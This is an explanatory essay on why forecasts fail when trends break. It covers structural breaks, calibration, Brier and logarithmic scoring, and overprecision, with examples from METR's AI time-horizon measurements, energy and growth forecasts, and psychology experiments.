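# Overconfidence in stable trends and the estimation of discontinuous AI risks

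## What are a stable trend, a discontinuity and a calibrated estimate?

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by continuing its past course. Planners use it for population, energy demand and economic output and, more recently, for the abilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Forecasters who use it assume, often without saying so, that the process behind the past data will keep working in the same way. This is the stable-trend assumption. It often holds, which is why extrapolation is useful. When it fails, the outcome can fall far outside the forecast's stated margin, and the consequences are worst when the quantity bears on a possible disaster.

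METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 320 minutes. It also gave three doubling times for the best models' horizons: 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Suppose two forecasters start from 320 minutes and project one year ahead. The one who uses the full series gets about 19 hours, and the one who uses the trend since 2024 gets about 92 hours. Both calculations are correct, but the forecasters disagree about which past period still describes how the horizon is growing.

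### Four sources of forecast error

If a quantity stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year, the obvious forecast for five years ahead is 610. That forecast can be wrong in four ways.

- *Faulty calculation.* The forecaster multiplies 2 by 5, writes down 12 and announces 612. Checking the work removes the error.
- *Imprecise estimation.* The forecaster has only a few past readings, and the true rate could be anything from 1.5 to 2.5 units a year. The answer then lies between 607.5 and 612.5. More data would narrow it.
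- *Chance.* The quantity wanders a few units above and below its trend from year to year, so 607 or 613 would surprise nobody. Neither checking nor more data helps here.
- *A false assumption about the process.* In the fourth year somebody invents a new method, and the quantity reaches 800. The arithmetic was right and the old rate was well known, but the forecast misses by 190 units.

These sizes are invented, so they don't show which error does the most damage in practice, and the answer varies. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) examines the errors that can enter a single horizon estimate. A mistaken term in the fitting procedure had inflated recent models' horizons, and correcting it lowered them by up to 20%. The assumed shape of the curve linking task length to success matters more, because reasonable alternatives lower recent models' horizons by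 up to 35%. The largest uncertainty comes from having only about 230 tasks in the test suite, which often leaves the estimates uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Chance also affects the results, because each model typically gets just eight attempts at a task. These errors all concern the measurement of one point. A forecast also has to project from that point into the future, where a false assumption can do more damage.

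*Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting* (Hendry and Mizon, 2014) draws a related distinction between an extreme result and a changed process. Some distributions have heavy tails, which means that very large values are rare but do occur. If the distribution is known and doesn't change, a forecaster can work out the odds of such a value in advance, as with dice. If the distribution shifts unexpectedly, the old odds no longer apply.

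One surprising observation is not enough to tell which of these has happened, but a second observation helps. For any distribution with a finite variance, the chance of a result ten or more standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) from the mean is at most 1 in 100. The chance of two such results in a row, if they are independent, is at most 1 in 10,000. So a reading of 800 looks like a freak year if the next reading is 612 again, but like a new process if the next two are 802 and 804.

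### Three kinds of break

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data. It can change the level, growth rate or variability of the data, and each kind of change affects a forecast differently.

In a level shift, the quantity jumps from 600 units to 800 and then resumes growing by 2 units a year. The forecaster makes one very large error, but can then apply the old growth rate again from the new level.

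A change in growth rate is harder to see. If growth rises from 2 to 10 units a year, the forecast is 8 units short after one year, which is easy to dismiss as chance. After five years the forecast is 40 units short, and the gap is still widening.

A change in variability can make a forecaster's stated confidence badly wrong even if the central forecast is still right. Suppose the yearly swings around the trend have a standard deviation of 3 units. A range of 6 units either side of the forecast then captures about 95% of outcomes. If the standard deviation rises to 15, the same range captures about 31%.

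Real breaks often combine a jump with a change in the rate of progress. In 1987 a new ceramic raised the highest known superconducting temperature by the equivalent of 140 years of earlier progress, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of historical cases from a research group that studies the future of AI. The rate of progress rose at about the same time, from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both kinds of change on three of the four AI measures it examined. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. On the fourth measure, a coding test with tight limits on attempts and tools, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for that test, so it could have missed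 a break.

It is hard to tell a jump from a change of pace while it is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast that company's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model and no other change of pace, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule that out. Outsiders are poorly placed to judge because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the pace has changed, next year's gain should be nearly twice as large as earlier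 ones, whereas after a single step it should be about the same as them.

### Measuring a discontinuity in years

A discontinuity is a change far larger than the past trend would give in the same time. To compare jumps in ship size with jumps in chess ratings, AI Impacts converts them into years of past progress:

discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly progress − years elapsed

In the group's own 600-unit example, a quantity that had been growing by 2 units a year rose from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential growth, the same method uses doublings instead of units.

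AI Impacts labels a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and anything above that "large". It calls a jump "robust" if it clearly departs from a well-established trend, which one of its researchers judges case by case. It found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied, but it had picked those trends because they looked likely to contain them. Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, catching up does not count as a discontinuity, so if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. The methodology also does not reset the expected growth rate after a single jump, though it generally does after two in a row.

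One weakness of this measure is that the result depends on which curve the analyst fits to past data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if the earlier trend was hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate was itself rising. The result also depends on the choice of scale because, as the essay *General capability* points out, a small gain in a benchmark score can be a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Converting scores into years removes the units but doesn't solve this problem.

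A field that already moves fast, such as AI, will hardly ever show a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure. If Anthropic made two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in one year, the discontinuity would be about one year, even if all the progress came at once. AI Impacts' lowest threshold is ten years, yet doubling the pace could upset any plan that assumed the old pace. So a finding of "no discontinuity" does not mean that change was slow. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes the same distinction, drawing on the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He counts progress as continuous if very powerful AI arrives before incredibly powerful AI. He expects years between the two, but the definition does not require a gap that long.

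### Jumps in capability, jumps in harm

A sudden jump in what a technology can do may not cause a sudden jump in its effects. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity of roughly 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they improved explosive power per unit of cost, though the evidence was weak. Penicillin was a medical breakthrough, but it caused no discontinuity of ten years or more in American deaths from syphilis. A technology's effects also depend on its cost, how quickly people adopt it and what alternatives already exist.

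Conversely, harm can appear suddenly while capability grows smoothly, because some tasks become possible only above a certain level of skill. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and the best score has risen steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. If a dangerous task required a hypothetical 164 points, the leading model would reach that score in August 2026 at this rate, with no unusual change in the index that month. There would be no earlier record of harm from the task, since no previous model could do it. This is a discontinuous risk, one whose likelihood or size can rise abruptly, so that past losses are a poor guide to it.

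At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for non-reasoning models, the same threshold would have been more than two years away instead of one. A break in the trend can therefore bring a threshold closer, but steady progress can also reach it without a break.

### Probability, impact and calibration

An estimate of a risk includes the probability that an event will happen within a stated period and its impact, which is the size of the harm if it does happen, measured in deaths, money or some other unit. The period matters because a 2% chance each year adds up to about 18% over ten years, if the yearly chances are independent. Multiplying probability by impact gives the expected loss. A 50% chance of losing 10 units has an expected loss of 5 units, while a 2% chance of losing 500 units has an expected loss of 10. The less likely event is more serious by this measure, and an error of one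 percentage point in its probability would change its expected loss by 5 units.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance, about one in ten happens. Testing calibration takes many forecasts, because a single outcome can't show whether a probability was right. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. Someone who gives every day in a rainy month the same average chance of rain may be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

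The corresponding fault in ranges is overprecision, which means that the truth falls outside a forecaster's 90% ranges, for example, more than 10% of the time. Assuming a stable trend leads to overprecision because a range calculated from a model usually allows for chance, and perhaps for imprecise estimation, but not for the possibility that the model stops applying. Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, by Jennifer Castle and David Hendry, gives an example. A standard model fitted to British output from 2017 to 2019 produced 95% ranges for 2020 that were tiny compared with the fall in output that came with the pandemic.

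Scoring rules turn a record of probabilities and outcomes into a number. For a single forecast, the Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event happens that the forecaster had given a probability near zero, the Brier score is close to its maximum of 1, but the logarithmic score can be arbitrarily large.

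| Stated probability of an event that then happens | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 9.21 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a good estimate of a rare disaster's probability from one that is far too low. The score can never exceed 1, so lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.01% adds almost nothing to the penalty when the event occurs, while the logarithmic penalty doubles. Suppose a class of events happens 1% of the time, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of 100. The second forecaster's average Brier score is only about 1% worse than the first's, but the average logarithmic score is about 65% worse.

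Because the logarithmic rule penalises confident errors so severely, a few surprises can dominate the result. This happened when METR fitted its time horizons, using a procedure that in effect minimises a logarithmic score. The fitted curve gives models a near-certain chance of success on very short tasks, but they occasionally fail them. Each of these failures incurs a heavy penalty, so the procedure flattens the whole curve to reduce it. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Fitting by squared error, the principle behind the Brier score, makes these near-certain predictions much less influential.

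Neither rule can reliably identify the better forecaster from a short record. If a forecaster correctly gives 1% to each of a hundred independent events, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If none does, another forecaster who gave each event 0.01% will have the better score.

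## Do forecasts fail more from assumed stability than from faulty calculation?

Old forecasts can help answer this question because their target dates have passed and many forecasters recorded their assumptions. In *Forecasting* (1978), one of the broadest comparisons, the political scientist William Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts of national trends in population, economics, energy, transportation and technology, and looked for what separated the accurate ones from the rest.

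Ascher concluded that a forecast's accuracy depended mainly on its core assumptions, meaning the forecaster's basic view of the setting in which the trend would develop. The method is only a way to work out what those assumptions imply. When the assumptions hold, the choice of method is secondary or obvious, and a better method can't correct a forecast whose assumptions are wrong. For example, a demographer can add up births, deaths and migration correctly, but the total for twenty years ahead still depends on how many children people will be having by then.

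Ascher called the continued use of core assumptions after the evidence no longer supports them "assumption drag". When American birth rates rose in the 1940s, for example, population forecasters kept expecting them to fall back. Some delay is reasonable, because data arrive late and nobody can tell at first whether a change in trend will last. But this means a careful new forecast can contain an assumption that is already ten years old. More elaborate models did not solve the problem. In *The Forecasting Potential of Complex Models* (1981), Ascher called their accuracy in economics and energy "undistinguished", although he valued them for representing how the parts of a system depend on each other.

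Ascher's finding is a judgment about historical forecasts, in which assumptions and methods were not randomly assigned. Hindsight also makes it easy to attribute a bad forecast to a bad assumption. Moreover, core assumptions are not always about stable trends, since a forecaster can also assume a revolution that never comes. His work therefore gives stronger support to the importance of assumptions over methods than to the claim that assumed stability is the main cause of failure.

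### Energy forecasts for the year 2000

Forecasters in the 1970s often predicted American energy use for the year 2000, which makes that year a good test. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compares the actual figure, 105 exajoules, with a government summary of dozens of these forecasts. Actual use was at the very bottom of the forecast range, and almost every forecaster had thought such a low figure implausible. The forecasters had not foreseen that the economy would respond to the oil embargoes of the 1970s by using energy more efficiently, and they underestimated how uncertain their forecasts were.

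If calculation errors had been the main problem, some forecasts would have been too high and others too low. When dozens of teams miss in the same direction, they probably share a false assumption. Global growth forecasts show a similar pattern. According to the International Monetary Fund, those made ten years ahead were too high for every year but one from 2008 to 2018. But one financial crisis and the slow growth after it affected most of those years, so they are not eleven separate tests.

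Forecasters can share the assumption that a trend will slow, rather than that it will continue. Wagenvoort (2026) notes in *A brief exploration of S-curves* that energy forecasts have systematically underestimated the technologies most critical to replacing fossil fuels. Forecasters can make that error by expecting fast growth to level off too soon, in which case extending the trend would have given a better forecast.

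Some forecasters also had a motive for extending a trend. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected electricity demand from its past growth, in a report that Craig and colleagues say was meant to sell nuclear power plants. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, demand growth fell to a few percent a year. Nuclear costs did not fall as the Commission had predicted, and by the 1980s orders for new plants had stopped.

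Craig and colleagues use Hodges and Dewar's test for whether a model could ever deserve high confidence. People must be able to observe the situation and collect ample, accurate data on it. Its structure must also stay constant over time and when conditions outside the model vary. Satellite orbits meet all these conditions, so precise calculation gives precise predictions. Long-range energy use meets neither requirement of constancy, and more careful arithmetic cannot make up for that.

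Testing a model against past data doesn't solve the problem either. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, points out that modellers usually choose parameters to fit past patterns, so a model that reproduces them may still fail when the parameters change. A run of good short-term forecasts has the same weakness. Such tests can expose a poor model, but passing them does not show that a model is reliable. A forecaster can find a calculation error before the target date by checking the work, but may not discover a false assumption until the outcome is known.

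### The cost of an unnoticed shift

In the 1990s, the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry explained why wrongly assuming stability can lead to such large forecast errors. Standard forecasting theory assumes that the process never changes and that the model describes it correctly. Under those assumptions, the model's forecasts are right on average and have the smallest mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) possible with the same information. Clements and Hendry dropped both assumptions and listed the ways a forecast can go wrong, such as imprecise estimates, a badly specified model, mismeasured starting values and changes in the process. They concluded that shifts in the level around which a series moves are the main cause of systematic failure. After such a shift, the model's forecasts keep reverting towards the old level, so they repeatedly miss in the same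 direction.

A simple case gives the sizes. Suppose a series varies around a constant mean with a noise variance of 1, and a forecaster estimates the mean from 40 observations and uses it as the forecast. If the mean then moves by *d* standard deviations and the forecaster doesn't notice,

expected squared error = 1 (noise) + 1/40 (estimation) + *d*² (shift)

The mean squared error is 1.025 without a shift and 10.025 after a shift of three standard deviations. The shift adds 9, which is 360 times the 0.025 added by imprecise estimation. An arithmetic mistake that moved the forecast by three standard deviations would add as much error as the shift, but it would be much easier to find.

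Now suppose a second forecaster ignores the history and predicts that the next value will equal the last one. Noise affects both values, so the expected squared error is 2. That is almost twice as bad as the first forecaster's error in a stable world. But it is still 2 after a shift, because the last value already comes from the new level. If a share *p* of all forecasts comes after an unnoticed shift of three standard deviations, the two forecasters do equally well when

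1.025 + 9*p* = 2, which gives *p* ≈ 0.108

So the last value is the better forecast once more than about 11% of forecasts come after such a shift, though that threshold depends heavily on the size of the shift.

| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Added squared error | Share of forecasts above which the last value wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 97.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 24% |
| 3 | 9 | 11% |
| 5 | 25 | 4% |

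Shifts don't have to be frequent to reach these shares, because each one makes many forecasts worse. If the first forecaster always averages the latest 40 observations, those from before a shift drop out one at a time. After a shift of three standard deviations, the average becomes the better forecast again only after 27 new observations, or 27 years with yearly data. The errors over the whole recovery add up to enough that one such shift in about 118 observations makes the last value the better choice overall.

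However, the last value does not show that a shift is coming, so if the mean moves after that observation, both forecasters miss by about three standard deviations. The second does better only from the next forecast onwards. The first could use a statistical test for a break to decide when to discard the old data, but the test also needs some observations from after the shift.

The same reasoning applies to a growing quantity if the noisy series is its yearly growth, but errors in the growth rate then accumulate. Over five years, an unnoticed shift of three standard deviations adds 225 to the squared error, and imprecise estimation adds 0.625. The break-even share remains 11% because the penalty for relying on last year's growth rises in the same proportion.

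In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) tested a shift of similar size on artificial data. They generated monthly series of 144 observations in two versions, identical except that one jumped by three times the typical standard deviation, and used three methods to forecast the last 18 months. A method that repeats the previous year's values lost accuracy only if the jump fell within its last year of data. Automatic exponential smoothing, which fits the whole history, lost a little accuracy after any jump six or more months back. A neural network given only the latest 18 months did badly when the jump fell within those months, but earlier jumps hardly affected it. The choice of method can therefore matter a good deal after a break, which qualifies Ascher's view that it is secondary. Sprangers and colleagues work for the company that develops the software they used, but their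 results are consistent with how each method uses past data.

### German growth forecasts

The simple case can't show how often real forecasters face large shifts, or how much their assumptions contribute to their errors. In the Halle Institute for Economic Research paper *How Forecast Accuracy Depends on Conditioning Assumptions*, Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) measured that contribution for forecasts of German economic growth. They collected 1,390 forecasts for 1992 to 2018 from 12 institutions. These forecasts depend on assumptions about the world outside Germany, including the oil price, the exchange rate and growth in world trade. For 622 forecasts, the institutions had published all three assumptions, so the researchers could compare the errors in the assumptions with the errors in the forecasts.

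Over 75% of the variation in the squared growth errors was associated with the squared assumption errors. The researchers estimated that if every assumption had been right, the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical forecast error, would have fallen by only about a quarter, from 1.52 to 1.13 percentage points of growth.

Part of the difference between 75% and a quarter comes from taking a square root, since the squared error falls by 45%, from 2.31 to 1.28. The 75% figure also describes how errors differ between forecasts, not their average size. If two forecasts had squared errors of 1 and 5, and wrong assumptions contributed nothing to the first and 4 to the second, the assumptions would explain all of the difference between the two, but correcting them would still leave a squared error of 1 in each.

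The two figures also come from different regressions. The 75% comes from the simplest, which contains only the assumption errors. Engelke and colleagues obtained the reduction to 1.13 from a fuller version that also controls for the year and the institution. In a year such as 2009, when every institution misjudged both world trade and German growth, the fuller version attributes part of the shared error to the year. Its coefficient for world trade is 0.031, compared with 0.083 in the simplest regression.

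Wrong assumptions may not have caused all the forecast errors that were correlated with them. A forecaster who already expects a boom might raise the assumption about world trade to match, and both could then be wrong without the trade assumption having caused the forecast error. Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025), in *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy*, tried to remove this effect by using the average assumption error of the other institutions to isolate the part of each institution's error that its own growth forecast could not have influenced. They concluded that the ordinary regression had understated the effect of wrong assumptions, especially about world trade. In their preliminary tests, the trade coefficient rose from about 0.08 to between 0.10 and 0.11, while the effect of oil price errors remained ambiguous. Their method can't fully separate trade from other shocks, because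 a crisis that surprises everyone also raises the other institutions' errors.

A single abrupt change accounts for much of the result. When Engelke and colleagues left out the forecasts for 2009, only about 6% of the total, the trade coefficient in the fuller regression fell from 0.03 to 0.01. This fits Clements and Hendry's account, in which a few large shifts cause most forecast failures.

Some evidence also suggests that the institutions reasoned correctly from their assumptions. The correlation between German growth and world trade was 0.75 in their forecasts and 0.72 in the actual yearly figures, although the second number is uncertain because it is based on 27 years of data. They seem to have understood how German growth moves with world trade, but often misjudged how world trade would change.

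An outside assumption can be wrong without assuming stability. Forecasters often hold the exchange rate or the oil price at its current level, which assumes stability. But they may also take an oil price from the futures market or a trade figure from another model, and these can imply a change that doesn't happen. The 75% includes errors of both kinds. It excludes errors from assumptions about Germany itself, even though the institutions tended to predict a return to trend growth at longer horizons. Since Engelke and colleagues did not measure calculation errors separately, their results show that assumptions matter a great deal, but not how much of the error came from assumed stability.

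### Missed recessions

A recession is a clearer case because growth stops. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani studied growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018). The consensus of private forecasters had predicted only five of the 153 recessions by April of the year before each one.

That count overstates the forecasters' failure. Recessions came in roughly one year in ten, so a forecaster who saw a 30% chance of one next year, three times the usual rate, would still publish a central forecast of growth. The slow revisions are stronger evidence against the forecasters. They generally expected a recession year to be different, but misjudged the depth of the downturn by a wide margin until the year was almost over. Private and official forecasts were virtually identical, which suggests shared assumptions rather than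 individual errors. Forecasters also missed strong booms, so the problem was not simply optimism.

### A year of AI time horizons

METR's time horizons allow a similar check on AI. METR plots the horizons of leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Anyone who extends that line assumes the trend will stay stable. METR's published doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, was based on models released since 2019.

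Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, in February 2026. The old trend would have put its horizon at

60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes

That is about 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times as long. The horizon would have had to double every 97 days to reach 12 hours in that time.

The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a much smaller effect. The correction lowered recent horizons by at most 20%, so a corrected horizon of 12 hours could have been no more than 15 hours before. At a doubling time of 97 days, that difference equals about a month of progress. The correction concerned how each model was measured, not whether the old pace would continue.

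However, this comparison uses only two models, and each may lie above or below the trend. Measurement error is also a more serious rival explanation than the corrected mistake, because many of METR's estimates are uncertain by a factor of two. If the true horizons were 2 hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 6 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon only tripled, almost exactly as the old trend predicted. This would require two large errors in opposite directions, but the two measurements alone can't rule it out.

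The trends that METR fitted to many models are better evidence that the pace had changed. Extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 131-day trend for models since 2023 gives 6.2 hours for February 2026, and the 89-day trend for models since 2024 gives 14.8 hours. METR calculated these trends before its correction, so the corrected doubling times would be somewhat longer. It also calculated them in January 2026, so a forecaster in February 2025 could not have used them. But METR had noted in its first paper on time horizons, in 2025, that progress might have accelerated in 2024. A forecaster who read that paper had reason to doubt the seven-month trend, but not enough data to choose a replacement with confidence.

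### When the calculation was at fault

Calculation errors can do great damage, and they are the likely cause of a failed forecast when the process is stable. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software gave the thrusters' impulse in pound-force seconds while another team's software read the figures as newton-seconds, an error of a factor of about 4.45. The laws that govern a spacecraft's path had not changed, and an accurate calculation would have kept it on course.

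The best-known case in economics is less clear. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010) that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of national output had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians cited the 90% threshold to support spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin reworked the data in 2013 and found average growth of 2.2% a year. They also found that a spreadsheet formula had left out five countries.

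However, the formula error accounts for only about 0.3 points of the 2.3-point difference. Most of the rest came from missing years of data and from the way Reinhart and Rogoff weighted countries. A single year in New Zealand, when output fell by 7.6%, counted as much as 19 years of growth in Britain. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet mistake but defended their weighting. Their result was also an average of past growth, not a forecast. Politicians who used it to predict the effects of new debt were assuming that the old relationship between debt and growth would hold, and correcting the spreadsheet could not test that assumption.

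JPMorgan Chase found a purer calculation error while investigating its 2012 trading loss of about $6 billion. A spreadsheet in one of its risk models divided by the sum of two rates instead of the intended average. Since the sum is twice the average, the mistake probably halved the model's measure of volatility and made the bank's positions look safer than they were. Anyone who checked the formula could have found the error before the loss.

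## Why are forecasters too sure that a trend will hold?

A forecaster can be too sure of a trend without any bias and without any mistake in the calculation, because a model's 90% range is conditional on the process staying the same. The chance that the outcome really falls inside the range also depends on what happens if the process changes:

true coverage = (1 − *b*) × coverage if the trend holds + *b* × coverage if it breaks

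Here *b* is the chance of a structural break before the target date. Suppose that chance is 20%, and that the range would contain only 10% of the outcomes that could follow a break. Then the true coverage is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

The outcome will fall outside this "90%" range about 26% of the time instead of 10%. Longer forecasts miss more often. If the 20% chance of a break applies to the next five years and the yearly risk stays the same, the chance of a break within ten years is 36%, and the outcome will fall outside the range 39% of the time.

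Widening the range a little doesn't solve the problem. Even a range that included every possible outcome of the stable trend would contain the true outcome only 82% of the time. To reach 90%, it would also have to include at least half of the outcomes that could follow a break. The forecaster therefore needs some idea of what a break would look like, and can't get it from a model fitted to a stable period. Forecasters have to use their own judgment for that part, and people usually judge their own uncertainty poorly.

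### Ranges that are too narrow

Psychologists measure overprecision by asking people for ranges around numbers researchers can check. In one of the first such studies, *A progress report on the training of probability assessors* (1969), Alpert and Raiffa asked for ranges that had a 50% chance of containing the true value. Twice as many true values fell outside the ranges as inside. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the early experiments in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976) and found that wider ranges, which should have missed only 2% of true values, missed 20% to 50%.

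In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004), Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman studied why people's ranges contain the true value less often than people expect. They found that the main cause was that the ranges were systematically too narrow for what people knew. Some were only 40% as wide as they should have been. Inconsistent widths also played a part, because ranges that are too narrow lose more hits than ranges that are too wide gain.

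How overconfident people appear also depends on how researchers ask the question. When Soll and Klayman asked people directly for an 80% range, the range contained the true answer 39% of the time. When they asked separately for a low number and a high number, each with a 90% chance of being on the right side of the true answer, the range contained it 57% of the time. The two questions are logically the same, so part of the overprecision in these experiments comes from the method, but both results are well below 80%.

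Expertise doesn't necessarily reduce overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2008), McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked students at a university in San Diego and computing professionals to answer questions about the university and the computer industry with ranges. Each group was expert in one of the two subjects. Experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

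Weather forecasters are the main exception to this overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues found them quite well calibrated in giving probabilities for events such as rain, and some data suggested that their temperature ranges were not too narrow either. They make forecasts every day and soon learn the outcome. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that such prompt, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that most people get patchy, late and biased feedback. Someone who makes one five-year forecast after another sees only eight outcomes in a 40-year career. If each five-year period has a 20% chance of a break, there is a 41% chance that the first four periods contain none. The forecaster would then have twenty years of evidence that the model's ranges were about right.

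The statistician Andrew Gelman proposes a correction in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025). He assumes that an intuitive range contains the truth about a third of the time, as in Alpert and Raiffa's study. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), the range then has to be about 1.5 times as wide to reach 50%, and three times as wide as that to reach 95%. This would make the ranges too wide if the forecaster had already allowed for overprecision. For example, the first step would raise a range's coverage from 50% to 69%. Alpert and Raiffa doubted that a general instruction to widen ranges would be enough, because results varied so much between people and between questions.

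In most of these experiments, people answer factual questions, such as how long the Nile is. The experiments show that people overrate what they know, but they don't test whether people expect trends to continue.

### Underestimating fast growth

Experiments on growth are more like forecasting. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Continuing the trend gives about 22,000, but 90% of the participants gave less than half that.

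According to Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people extrapolate exponential growth as a much slower exponential rather than a straight line, typically with less than a fifth of the true exponent. With exactly a fifth, the pollution index would grow by about 22% a year instead of 172%, and it would reach only about 400. Showing people more of the series didn't help. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people did better when Timmers and Wagenaar presented the series as a decreasing one, as one might give land per person instead of people per square kilometre. Even then, only about a quarter of participants extrapolated the numbers correctly.

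People saw plenty of exponential growth during the pandemic but still tended to underestimate it. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), Schonger and Sele asked participants how many infections 974 cases would grow to in 30 days. Half read a daily growth rate, and the other half read the equivalent doubling time.

| Growth as described to participants | Median answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
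| 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubling every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 |

When growth was 26% a day, the median answer was too low by a factor of 67. Stating the same growth as a doubling time reduced the error to a factor of about four, and for the slower growth the median answer was slightly too high.

This bias differs from overprecision because the participants' mistake was failing to see what would happen if the growth rate held, rather than being too sure that it would. A forecaster with a calculator can avoid this mistake, but the same intuition may still affect what forecasters and their readers find plausible, since 22,000 looks absurd next to 148. That could help explain why energy forecasters have so often expected fast-growing technologies to level off too soon, though these experiments did not test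 that explanation.

### Causes missing from the list

Forecasters can try to allow for breaks by listing what might cause one. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice when such a list is incomplete. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Theirs covered the reasons a car might not start, such as a flat battery or vandalism, and ended with a branch for "all other problems". Some participants saw the full tree and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. Others saw a version without three of the main branches.

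People who saw the shorter tree should have moved the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems". In one comparison, this would have raised that branch from about 8% of failures to 47%, but they gave it only 14%. Experienced mechanics did better, but still gave it 22% when it should have had 44%.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate the causes left out of a fault tree. The missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which failures belong under "all other", or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. If trust contributes, a risk list from a respected organisation could make readers less alert to the risks it omits.

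An incomplete list of causes makes a forecaster's range overconfident. Suppose a forecaster gives the known causes of a break a combined chance of 10% and allows 2% for everything else. With the coverage figures used earlier, the forecaster would calculate a true coverage of about 80%. If the unlisted causes really deserve 10%, the true coverage is 74%. Fischhoff and colleagues measured the neglect of missing causes only for cars, so applying their result to trends is a plausible inference.

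### Scientists' and forecasters' published ranges

Overprecision also appears in published work, even though researchers have time, data and a reputation to protect. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), by Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, compared historical measurements with later values and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge put the speed of light at 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is now about 299,792, so his error was four times his stated margin.

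The speed of light had not changed, so this was not a structural break. But Birge's margin, like a trend forecaster's range, was conditional. He allowed for the errors that physicists knew about and assumed that the experiments had no others.

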